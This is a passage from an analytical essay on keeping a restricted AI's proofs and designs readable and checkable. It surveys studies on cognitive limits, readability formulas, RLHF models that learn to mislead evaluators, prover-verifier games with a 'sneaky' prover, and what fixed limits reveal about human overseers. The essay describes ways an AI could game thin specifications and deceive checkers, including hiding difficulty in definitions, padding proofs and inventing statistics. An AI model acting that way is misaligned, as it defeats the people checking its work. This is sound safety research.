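Each of the two versions had three experiments. One varied the number of rules (two, five or ten) and the number of terms in each conclusion (two or five). Another varied the number of newly defined concepts (one, three or five), which were combinations of conditions such as "rainy and grumpy", and whether each concept had a name or was written out in full wherever the rules used it. The last varied how many times the same conditions appeared in the rules, from two to five.

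The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't stop for a long break. The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Medicine version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
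| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

New concepts slowed people most, each adding as much time as five or six extra rules. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of concepts, because the questions required people to use every concept but let them skim past rules that didn't apply. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of length was statistically reliable in only one version, which was the medicine version according to the paper's tables but the food version according to its text.

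The researchers had expected names to help, since a name shortens the rules that use it, but people were faster when the concepts stayed unnamed. The most likely reason is that each concept appeared only twice. By the formula for naming repeated fragments, naming a four-word phrase that appears twice saves one word, but the reader has to find the definition on another line and remember what the name means. Each question was about a new alien, so the reader had little chance to get used to the name.

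By contrast, Ute Schmid and colleagues found in 2016 that intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work out a program's answers faster when they could recognise what the concepts stood for. This fits the distinction between the concept library and new definitions, since a reader doesn't have to learn a term she already knows. A system that would use a new term only twice would probably do better to write the phrase out. Lage and colleagues' results also suggest that designers should put more effort into limiting new definitions than into limiting repeated terms. The tutors who judged students' proof steps had similar priorities.

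None of the changes to the explanations had a reliable effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked people to be accurate, so people took longer over harder explanations. In pilot studies where people had to hurry, accuracy fell a great deal. Output that goes over the limits may therefore cause mistakes mainly when readers are short of time.

The kind of question did affect accuracy. People were worst at deciding whether the answer would change if a fact changed, and in most of the experiments these questions also took them significantly longer than predictions. In the experiments on length, with the same kind of rules, the odds of answering these questions correctly were about a quarter or less of the odds for predictions. Engineers often ask this sort of question, such as whether a bridge design would still be safe with a heavier load. A limit that suits a reader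 who only wants to follow an argument may be too loose for one who wants to change something in it.

The 367 people in the analysis were only 41% of those recruited. Some of the rest were clicking through for the money, but others may have failed the practice questions because they found such rules hard, and the results don't apply to them. People also rated an explanation as easier when they had answered faster. It may really have been easier, but Mechanical Turk workers also earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they have another reason to like short tasks.

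### Complexity scores for code

Since the 1970s, software engineers have used formulas to estimate how hard code is to understand. In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple program is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Cognitive Complexity, a newer score from the software company SonarSource, adds points when one decision is nested inside another. Three decisions score 4 on McCabe's measure whether they are in a row or nested inside one another. On SonarSource's measure, they score 3 in a row and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 when nested.

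The newer score comes closer to counting the items a reader must keep in mind at once, because a reader inside the third nested decision has to remember the outcomes of the first two. Like the readability test, it needs no data about the reader.

Tests of such scores have had mixed results. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 measures of code, its documentation and developers with 444 evaluations of how well developers understood pieces of code. No single measure captured understanding. In 2020 Marvin Muñoz Barón, Marvin Wyrich and Stefan Wagner tested Cognitive Complexity by combining data from ten earlier experiments, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it as harder. The score was less clearly related to whether they understood the code correctly.

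For both Strannegård's memory-limited proofs and Lage and colleagues' rule sets, complexity predicted how long readers took much better than it predicted their mistakes. This is probably because readers slow down when they notice difficulty, and so avoid many errors. The remaining mistakes may come from places that looked easy. If so, a proof's low complexity score is not evidence that readers will find the errors in it.

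### Two features or eight

Most of these experiments tested whether people could use a correct explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, also tested whether people noticed when a model was wrong. Their experiments had 3,800 participants in total, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

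Participants saw a model that predicted apartment prices from either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula (the researchers call this a clear model), and others saw only the price it predicted. Participants then estimated what the model would predict for an apartment and what the apartment was really worth.

The extra features barely changed the model's accuracy. A table in the preprint *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) lists the predictions for fourteen test apartments, twelve of them with a known price. Averaged over those twelve, the two-feature model was off by about $218,000 and the eight-feature model by about $216,000. Their predictions for the same apartment never differed by much more than $90,000. Limiting a model to two features won't preserve accuracy this well on every problem, but here any difference in how people handled the two models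 had little to do with the models' accuracy.

People who saw the formula with few features were best at working out what the model would predict, so by this measure small, open explanations work as designers would hope. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the cognitive window, because the experiments were far larger and the researchers didn't have to estimate any limit from the results.

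Being able to predict the model's output did not make people follow its advice more closely. Participants who saw the formula were less able to detect and correct the model's large mistakes than those who saw only its price estimate. In one example from the preprint's table, the two-feature model valued an apartment at $1.19 million when its actual price was $649,000, and the eight-feature model valued it at $1.10 million.

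Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the probable reason is information overload. A person working through a formula has less attention left for the apartment itself and may not notice that it is unusual. If so, the formula would be a kind of extraneous load for the task of spotting errors, even though she needs it to predict the model's output.

How far this applies to proofs depends on the kind of error. A reader has to see the steps of a proof to find mistakes in them. A proof checker can also find those mistakes, but it can't determine whether the formal statement matches the problem she cares about, and she may pay less attention to that question when she is busy with forty lines of algebra. For an engineering design, the result matters more. Someone who checks each line of the calculation may miss that the soil under the bridge is unlike any the formula was meant for. It might help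 to have her judge the unusual features of the case before she sees the calculation, though this is a guess.

### When more detail helps

Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson and another by Tapio Elomaa, which found that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. A decision tree with five questions is clearly easier to follow than one with 5,000. The disagreement is about moderate sizes, where a small model may leave out information people need to understand its answer.

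In 2013 Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied how people learned to understand a recommendation system. They varied how much of the truth about the system an explanation contained and whether everything in it was true. Including more of the truth was important for helping people build an accurate picture of how the system worked. The study was qualitative, so it did not measure the size of this effect.

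Adrian Bussone and colleagues found in 2015 that overly detailed explanations from systems that advise doctors increased the doctors' trust but also led them to rely on the system too much. Doctors given short explanations or none didn't rely on it too much, but they trusted it less. The best length therefore depends on whether a designer mainly wants doctors to accept good advice or to catch bad advice.

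The form of an explanation may matter as much as its size. A 1992 study found that people preferred decision trees to tables, but a 2011 study found that they preferred tables and used them more accurately. Lage and colleagues' pilot participants found rules easier to follow than the same content in paragraphs, and they did better when colour marked the conditions and conclusions. The four parameters don't cover these choices, but designers can settle them with ordinary layout tests before the system produces anything.

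These findings are compatible with using limits, as long as designers don't limit only size. A system limited only by length would give the argument about buses and ferries as a single line, which hardly anyone could follow.

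## Outputs that meet the limits and still fail the reader

By the 1970s, US military specifications increasingly required technical manuals to reach a set score on a readability formula. The Navy alone had about 25 million pages of manuals, too many to test on sailors. The military's experience is evidence of what happens when writers have to meet a numerical target.

### What a readability formula counts

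The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs, goes back to Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, who were writing for the Navy:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "The bridge will hold because the load is lower than the limit, although the limit falls when the steel is hot" has 21 words and 26 syllables, so its grade is 8.19 + 14.61 − 15.59, or about 7.2. Cutting the connecting words and adding full stops gives "The bridge will hold. The load is lower than the limit. The limit falls. The steel is hot." This version has 18 words, 21 syllables and four sentences, and its grade is about −0.1, which should suit a child who hasn't started school. But the reader no longer learns why the bridge will hold, and the warning that the limit falls when the steel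 is hot has become a claim that the steel is hot.

The formula only counts, so the original sentence would also score 7.2 with its words in reverse order. The readability test for proofs is better in this respect because each line must cite the lines it depends on.

George Klare, a readability researcher, knew that writers could cheat a readability score by mechanically shortening words and sentences. He advised them to choose familiar words and direct sentences, and expected comprehension to improve along with the score. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested this advice on Navy recruits. They rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test, replacing uncommon words, splitting long sentences, or doing both. They added connecting words where the text needed them, so their editing was much more careful than that in the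 bridge example.

| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Easier words | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions, read the passages and then answered. Easier words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%. Simpler sentences didn't help, and the weaker readers did slightly worse on the version with both changes than on the original. In the second experiment, 571 recruits worked under heavy time pressure. Easier words raised the weakest readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7%, and simpler sentences again gave the lowest scores, though that difference could have been due to chance.

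Across five experiments, the only change with a practical benefit was using easier words, which helped weak readers who had to answer from memory without knowing the questions beforehand. Simpler sentences helped readers least, although they improved the score most.

Duffy and U'Ren suspected that the formula works on existing text because conscientious writers use short words and also organise well, give examples and mark transitions. A writer who changes only the words and sentences improves the score without improving the organisation, examples or transitions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less accurate once people optimise for it. Duffy and U'Ren also cite a 1973 study in which teaching readers the unfamiliar words in a text raised their vocabulary scores by 20% but did not improve their comprehension. A system that teaches a reader new terms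 before a proof shouldn't assume she can then follow the proof.

Programs can optimise a formula much harder than writers can. *Keep it Simple* (2021) describes a system that learns to simplify text, with the Flesch-Kincaid grade as part of its training score. Lower grades stop improving that score once the text reaches a target. *Text Simplification by Tagging* (2021) points out that the formula ignores the source text, so a system that answered every request with "It is so." would get a grade of −2.6. Teerapaun Tanprasert and David Kauchak titled a 2021 paper "Flesch-Kincaid is not a text simplification evaluation metric", but *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) still used the formula to compare language models.

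### Ways around a thin specification

The limits on live items, premises, library facts, definitions and length are better founded than a syllable count, but a system can meet them and still produce output no reader can use.

**No visible plan.** A reader can check every line of a proof with 1,200 easy lines and still not know how the proof works. Designers could require the system to divide the proof into groups of at most five lines, those groups into larger groups of at most five, and so on, and to state before each group what it proves. They would also have to forbid lines outside a group from using anything inside it except the stated result. Otherwise the system could cut the proof every five lines, regardless of its structure. For 1,200 lines, this takes 301 headings (240 + 48 + 10 + 2 + 1), which adds about a quarter to the length. Some headings will still be useless, since a true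 statement can fill half a page with symbols without showing the reader where the proof is going.

**Difficulty inside definitions.** If a new definition can combine four familiar parts, and definitions can be nested three deep, a single term can stand for 4³ = 64 library concepts. A line that compares two such terms counts as having two premises, but the reader may have to think about 128 concepts. An AI rewarded for low counts would have an incentive to move the hard part of a proof into its definitions.

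To prevent this, designers could count a term's parts toward the reader's limit of four items whenever a proof opens the term. The proof checker would reject any line that depends on a new term's contents unless the line explicitly opens the term. Opening a four-part term would then use up the whole limit. Fully unpacking a 64-concept term would take 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 such lines, so proofs that rely on their definitions would get much longer. Some of the added length would just expose difficulty that the definitions had hidden.

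A proof can meet the limits and still contain true but irrelevant lines. For example, the proof that odd squares are one more than a multiple of 8 includes the line "k(k + 1) is even". The system could add "k(k + 1) + 1 is odd", which is true and easy to follow but useless. A program can catch this by requiring every line except the last to be used by a later line. The system can still meet this rule by using the useless line to derive "k(k + 1) is even" a second time. To catch such detours, the program has to remove lines, adjust the remaining citations, and run the proof checker on what is left.

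This check would also delete examples and remarks that help the reader, which is why the Mizar developers leave such deletions to the author. Designers could allow a fixed share of marked remarks, say one line in ten, and accept that some will be padding. The problem is worse in an engineering argument, because no program can tell which lines the conclusion needs. A long list of passed safety tests looks like evidence that a bridge is safe, even if none of the tests concerns the soil it stands on.

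A theorem can be correct and still mean something other than what the reader expects. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 4 is 0. This makes n − (n + 1) = 0 a theorem for every natural number n, though most readers would expect −1. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, any claim about all odd multiples of 4 is true, because there are none.

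Requiring two or three worked instances with actual numbers would expose both problems. A reader who sees 3 − 4 = 0 will know that something is strange, and a theorem about odd multiples of 4 has no instances. But instances are hard to give for some theorems, such as those about fluid flow, and the system might choose ones that hide the problem. Designers could add a list of notations that people tend to misread. This list belongs in a separate filter, not in the AI, because it records what people overlook. It is safer still for people to write the formal statement themselves before the system starts, but they can do this only for problems they already know they want solved.

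### Training on human approval

Designers might prefer to let people judge outputs instead of trying to foresee every one of these tricks. Readers notice at once when a proof has no plan, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict the ratings, and then they train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

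*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model on human feedback affects people's ability to spot its mistakes. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

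For the questions, the researchers trained the model with two scores. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of users on a public site for comparing chatbots. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and how often their judgements were mistaken overall.

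| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Mistaken judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, score from judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, score from chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly ever more correct. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

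According to people's comments, the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. The trained model argued consistently, picked convenient quotations and invented statistics that people found authoritative. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, so the students gave up reading them and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test. A limit on complexity would have flagged many of these programs, so a fixed standard can catch some of the problems that approval training causes.

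Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They checked the code and found that the model had usually seen only the beginning of each story. In 86–88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough to determine the answer. The model that predicted people's ratings never saw the story at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When they gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, training on chatbot preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer rose without a rise in accuracy. Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation.

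Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the experiments with people, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. They also accept that training on approval gives a system an incentive to mislead. But their rerun changes how to interpret the original figures. Wen and colleagues had trained a model that usually couldn't find the right answer, and it learned to sound right instead. A model that can find the answer seems to do better by finding it. This is reassuring for routine problems but less so for the hardest ones, where people would most want a restricted AI and where it often won't be able to find the answer.

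The code review also suggested that a fixed limit can make output harder to read. Training capped programs at 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues think this may have pushed the model towards dense code that people couldn't read.

### Training against a weaker checker

OpenAI tried replacing the human judge with a small AI model. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its answers stayed right, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did when checking the model's earlier solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

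The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. In each round:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from all the earlier rounds.
2. The prover, when told to be helpful, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The same prover, when told to be sneaky, earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

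The verifier trains on the tricks that fooled it in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. Nobody rates clarity, but the researchers need to know the right answers.

After training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before training, and the solutions were correct much more often. But correctness rose only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax".

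The method has limits that matter for a very capable system. When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. The solutions were also hard to read when the two were the same size, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. The sneaky role also seems to matter. When they dropped it and trained the prover only to convince the verifier, people's accuracy didn't change measurably from round to round, though they warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

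Two features of the game are awkward for a restricted AI. First, the verifier is a GPT-4-family model trained on human text, with extra training on mathematics that included human-written proofs, so a prover trained against it learns indirectly from a model of how people write. Second, the game also trains a sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions that were harder for the verifier to fault were also harder for people to fault, and they welcomed this because it means that legibility carries over from machines to people. But deception carries over too, and the same network plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so designers who wanted an AI that didn't know how to fool people would be training it to fool them.

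The tricks are simple. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. A sneaky solution gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Each step is short and the arithmetic is right, so the solution would pass any limit on memory or step length. A proof checker would catch the error only after someone translated the story into formal statements.

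Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a second model to make unreadable solutions readable, and Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver for correctness alone, freeze it, and then train a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers. The translator loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing. On 1,024 test problems, 57.0% of the solver's answers and 56.9% of the translated ones were correct, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original prover-verifier game. They note that the original game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason privately before writing its proof.

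The design is close to using a separate program to rewrite a prover's output, and its results are the best evidence so far that making output readable needn't reduce accuracy. The results are weaker evidence that the translations are easier to read, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They report only that the solutions became shorter and better structured.

More capable models don't seem to write reasoning that is easier to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) collected 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models and gave weaker models unfinished portions to complete. The reasoning of the best-performing and the most concise models helped the weaker ones least. Common measures of legibility reward brevity and so miss how thoroughly a model writes out what it did, which is another reason not to rely on a length limit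 alone. The paper's measure of how much reasoning helps weaker models also predicted how well they could check it in mathematics and logic, though less well when the reasoning relied on facts.

### Whether a fixed standard can teach flattery

Someone who favours a fixed standard can admit that a system will learn to game every numerical limit, and still argue that this is better than having it game a judge, because it would then be learning about people instead of about the limits.

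When a system exploits a simple measure, people can usually see it. Wen and colleagues mention a 2017 summariser trained on how many words its summaries shared with human ones. The summaries were barely readable, and anyone could reject them. By contrast, a system trained on human approval can fool both the raters and the developers who check a few examples. Most ways of exploiting a thin specification are visible. A reader who meets a proof without a plan, or a definition containing 64 concepts, knows that she is lost, so the harm is wasted time. The misleading formal statement is the exception, because she believes she has understood it.

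But Wen's programming experiment is a counterexample to the general claim. The researchers trained the model with a fixed rule instead of human ratings. The rule gave a program full marks if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and the trained model still became better at getting wrong programs past people. They chose this rule because the students tended to check programs with two or three simple tests, so training on it rewarded the model for satisfying the students' habits. The rule's verdicts correlated with the students' judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as the students' judgements correlated with one another (0.63). The short length limit may have made the effect larger, but that is no reason to think a rule modelled on people's shortcuts is safe.

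A readability standard could do the same if people accept wrong text more readily when it is clear, and they may well do so. In the experiments on apartment prices, people who could see the model's formula were worse at catching its large mistakes. A system rewarded only for readability, with no check on its content, could then do well by writing short, simple lines that are wrong, as the sneaky prover did.

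Checking correctness removes most of this danger. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was correct, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The readability test for proofs already includes such a check, since it starts by running a proof checker. The argument for a fixed standard is weakest for engineering designs, which have no such checker and where a readable but wrong design could kill people.

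A fixed standard also improves only when people revise it, which they can do without training the AI. Designers can test readers on a sample of the output every few months, keep the results away from the AI, and adjust a limit when readers fail. As in Michie's standard for machine learning, the tests should measure what readers can do after reading.

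## What the parameters reveal about people

Four limits and a list of concepts give a restricted AI information about people, because people chose them. As Kumar and Garrabrant noted in *Thoughts on Human Models*, an abstract puzzle also contains information about people, and a puzzle that its designer tuned to represent a human problem contains more. They wanted low mutual information between what a system knows and what people want. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so a natural first step is to count the bits that designers give the system.

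### Counting the leak

The readability test has four numerical limits: earlier lines per step, library facts per step, live items, and total lines. If designers pick each limit from sixteen possible values, each choice takes 4 bits to specify, because 2⁴ = 16.

The library carries far more. There are about 2⁴⁷⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 concepts from 10,000 candidates, so the choice carries about 4,700 bits.

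| What the system receives | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Four limits with sixteen possible values each | 16 bits |
| A library of 1,000 concepts out of 10,000 | about 4,700 bits |
| One verdict, accept or reject | 1 bit |
| One verdict that names the failed condition and line, for a 200-line proof | about 10 bits |
| A problem statement of 100 words, at 10 bits a word | 1,000 bits |

These are upper limits. A verdict carries a full bit only if the system assigned equal probability to acceptance and rejection. If a filter accepts one proof in 57, each verdict carries about 0.13 bits on average. The figure for the library assumes that every list of 1,000 concepts is equally likely. If the system already had 1,000 university syllabuses and the library matched one of them, the library would provide only about 10 bits.

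A system also can't learn more from a fixed program's verdicts than the designers put into the program, however many it collects, because each verdict depends only on the output and the program. Verdicts from people aren't limited in this way, because a reader may react to anything in the text.

The last row of the table covers the channel that Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, the problem statements given to the system. Five problem statements could carry more information than the whole library, though the true figure is lower because English is predictable. Designers can't remove this channel, since the system needs problems to work on. The four limits carry very little information by comparison.

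### Why bits are a poor measure of danger

How useful a sentence is depends on what the listener already knows. Suppose a thief learns that the four-digit code to a safe is the owner's birthday. If the thief is a stranger, there are now 366 dates to try instead of 10,000 codes. A neighbour who remembers the birthday can open the safe at once.

Computer security researchers have a measure for this difference, which *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) credits to Smith. It is the logarithm of the factor by which a leak raises an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. If all dates are equally likely, the stranger's chance rises from 1/10,000 to 1/366, a leak of 4.8 bits, and the neighbour's rises to 1, a leak of 13.3 bits.

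Guessing the secret is only one thing an attacker might want. A later version of the measure therefore uses a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value to the attacker of taking action w when the secret is x. According to *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), the danger is the attacker's largest expected gain:

V = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x), summed over all possible secrets x.

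The probabilities p(x) represent what the attacker already believes. A thief who gets three tries has a different gain function from a thief who gets one. Researchers currently measure a leak by comparing the attacker's expected gain before and after the attacker sees what the system reveals, as *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) describes.

The designers of a restricted AI don't know what gain function it might have, if any, but they can still work out the most that learning the four limits could help it. A system that hasn't been told the limits could guess them at random and act on the guess, and it would be right once in 65,536 times. So learning the limits can multiply its chance of succeeding at anything by at most 65,536. A one-in-a-billion chance of some harmful success would rise to at most about one in 15,000.

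This is reassuring only about things the system could hardly do already. If it has a one in ten chance of getting a bad design past an engineer, then in the worst case knowing the limits could make success certain. For the library, the multiplier is 2⁴⁷⁰⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. Designers therefore have to consider the content of the facts.

### What the system could infer

A limit of four live items suggests a reader with a small memory, which could be a person or a cheap processor, since computer scientists use the same pebble game for machines. The rule that a definition is harder to use on the page where it first appears more clearly suggests a reader that learns with practice. A system that can keep thousands of lines in memory at once could conclude that its reader is much less capable than it is.

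The system could also infer that a person checks its output. A proof checker already confirms that each line is correct, so a demand for short steps makes sense only if someone reads them. The system can estimate how much checking the reader will put up with from a limit of 1,200 lines, but it can't tell whether she spends two minutes on a line or ten.

It is harder to work out where readers' checking is likely to fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A system given this finding could infer that readers may check less carefully when an output is close to every limit at once. But in the experiments on code and on rules about aliens, complexity predicted readers' mistakes only weakly, so a system given only the limits would predict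 those mistakes poorly.

The library reveals the most about its readers. Many entries on finite fields and elliptic curves suggest an interest in cryptography. Calculus without measure theory suggests a particular stage of training. French textbooks write an open interval as ]a, b[ where English ones usually write (a, b), so the notation can indicate where the readers studied. If designers group the concepts by textbook chapter, which seems best for readability, the groups show the order in which people learned them.

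Engineering standards reveal even more about people. The heights set for steps and handrails depend on body size, and the limits on how sharply trains may brake depend on how easily standing passengers fall over.

### Reading preferences from a single scene

All these inferences assume that a system can work out what people are like from what they chose. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed that a program can do this in simple simulated rooms.

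Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the middle of the room. But she has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is intact. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

For each of many possible sets of preferences, the robot's program calculates how likely a person with those preferences would be to leave the room as the robot finds it, adding up the probabilities of all the routes she might have taken. It then adopts the preferences that make the scene most likely. If half of Alice's shortest routes cross the vase and she doesn't care about it, the vase has a 1/2 chance of surviving one trip and a 1/1,024 chance of surviving ten. An intact vase after ten trips is therefore strong evidence that she does care.

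The program found such evidence in several scenes:

- Alice had left two apples in a basket that used to be empty. The robot had no instructions about apples, but it started to harvest them.
- A battery was missing and a toy train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and put the other battery in when the train needed it.
- A vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot inferred nothing about it and broke it.

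In the battery scene, the program also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because someone who dislikes batteries would leave nearly the same scene as someone who wants the train to run. A system that infers things about readers from a library could make the same kind of error.

Shah and colleagues chose the scenes to illustrate the idea. They gave the program an exact description of how each room worked and a list of features that might matter, such as broken vases. They say that a program with only one scene needs this help, because otherwise it can hardly distinguish the features people caused from the others.

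A restricted AI with a concept library would have the same difficulty. Almost any mathematician, human or not, would include prime numbers, so finding them in the library is hardly evidence about people. The system could learn about people from the other entries only if it knew how people choose concepts, which its designers have tried to leave out. Although the experiment is good evidence that human choices leave readable traces, it only weakly supports the claim that a system ignorant of people could read them.

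### The argument from very little data

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is about how much a very intelligent reader could extract from a message. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. The message stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. Over the following decades, people work out that the bits are pictures of a world with different physics. Much later, the senders patiently try to teach them the word for "rock", and people conclude that the senders have underestimated them and aren't very bright. People go on to infer how the senders think, talk them into giving access to their internet, and take over their world.

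The senders had reassured themselves that there is a bound on how much anyone can learn from a finite amount of data. Yudkowsky accepts the bound. Each new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that the bound is far higher than people imagine, and that even Einstein came nowhere near it. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

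The story is an argument by example, and nobody has tested it. Its arithmetic also depends on the size of the message. By Yudkowsky's rule, the four limits can separate only 65,536 equally likely possibilities. The first picture has 262,144 times as many bits as the limits do, so the argument is weak when applied to them.

This argument is stronger against the library, which is only about 900 times smaller than the first picture and, like the lesson about the rock, consists of things that teachers chose for a purpose. It is strongest against a long series of problems, because the people in the story learned the senders' psychology from a very long correspondence. A designer who worries about this argument should first limit how many problems a single copy of the system sees, and only then consider hiding the number four.

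### Whether the limits help a system mislead people

Recent persuasion experiments give some idea of which knowledge about people helps change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion on a political issue. Some models received information about the person they were talking to, such as her opinion and her reasons for it, or her age and party. This increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no personalization method increased it by more than one point.

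Asking the model to use facts and evidence made a bigger difference, raising the average change from 8.34 points, with an instruction simply to be persuasive, to 10.60. The number of checkable claims the models made accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Their claims also tended to be less accurate in the more persuasive settings. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model concentrated on information, compared with 78% otherwise.

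A later experiment directly limited how much the AI could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched AI systems against elite competitive debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies. The AI was still more persuasive, by 4.1 points. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took more than a minute and a half to write about 60. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words every 92 seconds, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

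People hardly noticed false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

In these experiments, how much the AI said had the strongest effect on persuasion, and a system can say more without knowing anything about a particular reader. A limit on total length restricts this whether or not the system knows the limit, so a designer who fears being talked into something should care more about setting the limits low than about hiding them. Low limits won't make the system harmless, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

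An important gap in this evidence is that no experiment tested a persuader that knew nothing about people in general. All the models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so the experiments compared a detailed model of people with a slightly more detailed one. The conversations were also about politics and charity, so the results may not apply to checking a proof. Most of the persuasion wore off, falling from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but an engineer who has to approve a bridge the same day would decide before that happened.

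Knowing people's cognitive limits seems to add little to a system's ability to mislead them. The most plausible harm is that a system trying to hide a weak point would surround it with as much valid, easy material as the reader will tolerate. A proof checker would still catch false steps in a proof. For an engineering design, the designers could require the shortest argument the system can find, and look harder when the length jumps without explanation.

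They could also have the reader commit to her own answer before she sees the system's. According to *AI Watchdog*, in single decisions this reduces overreliance more dependably than explanations do. But three interventions of this kind failed with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Leakage through feedback

The four limits reveal information about people to the system once, while each verdict it receives reveals more. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on people's verdicts, or on a rule that imitated them, can become better at getting wrong answers accepted.

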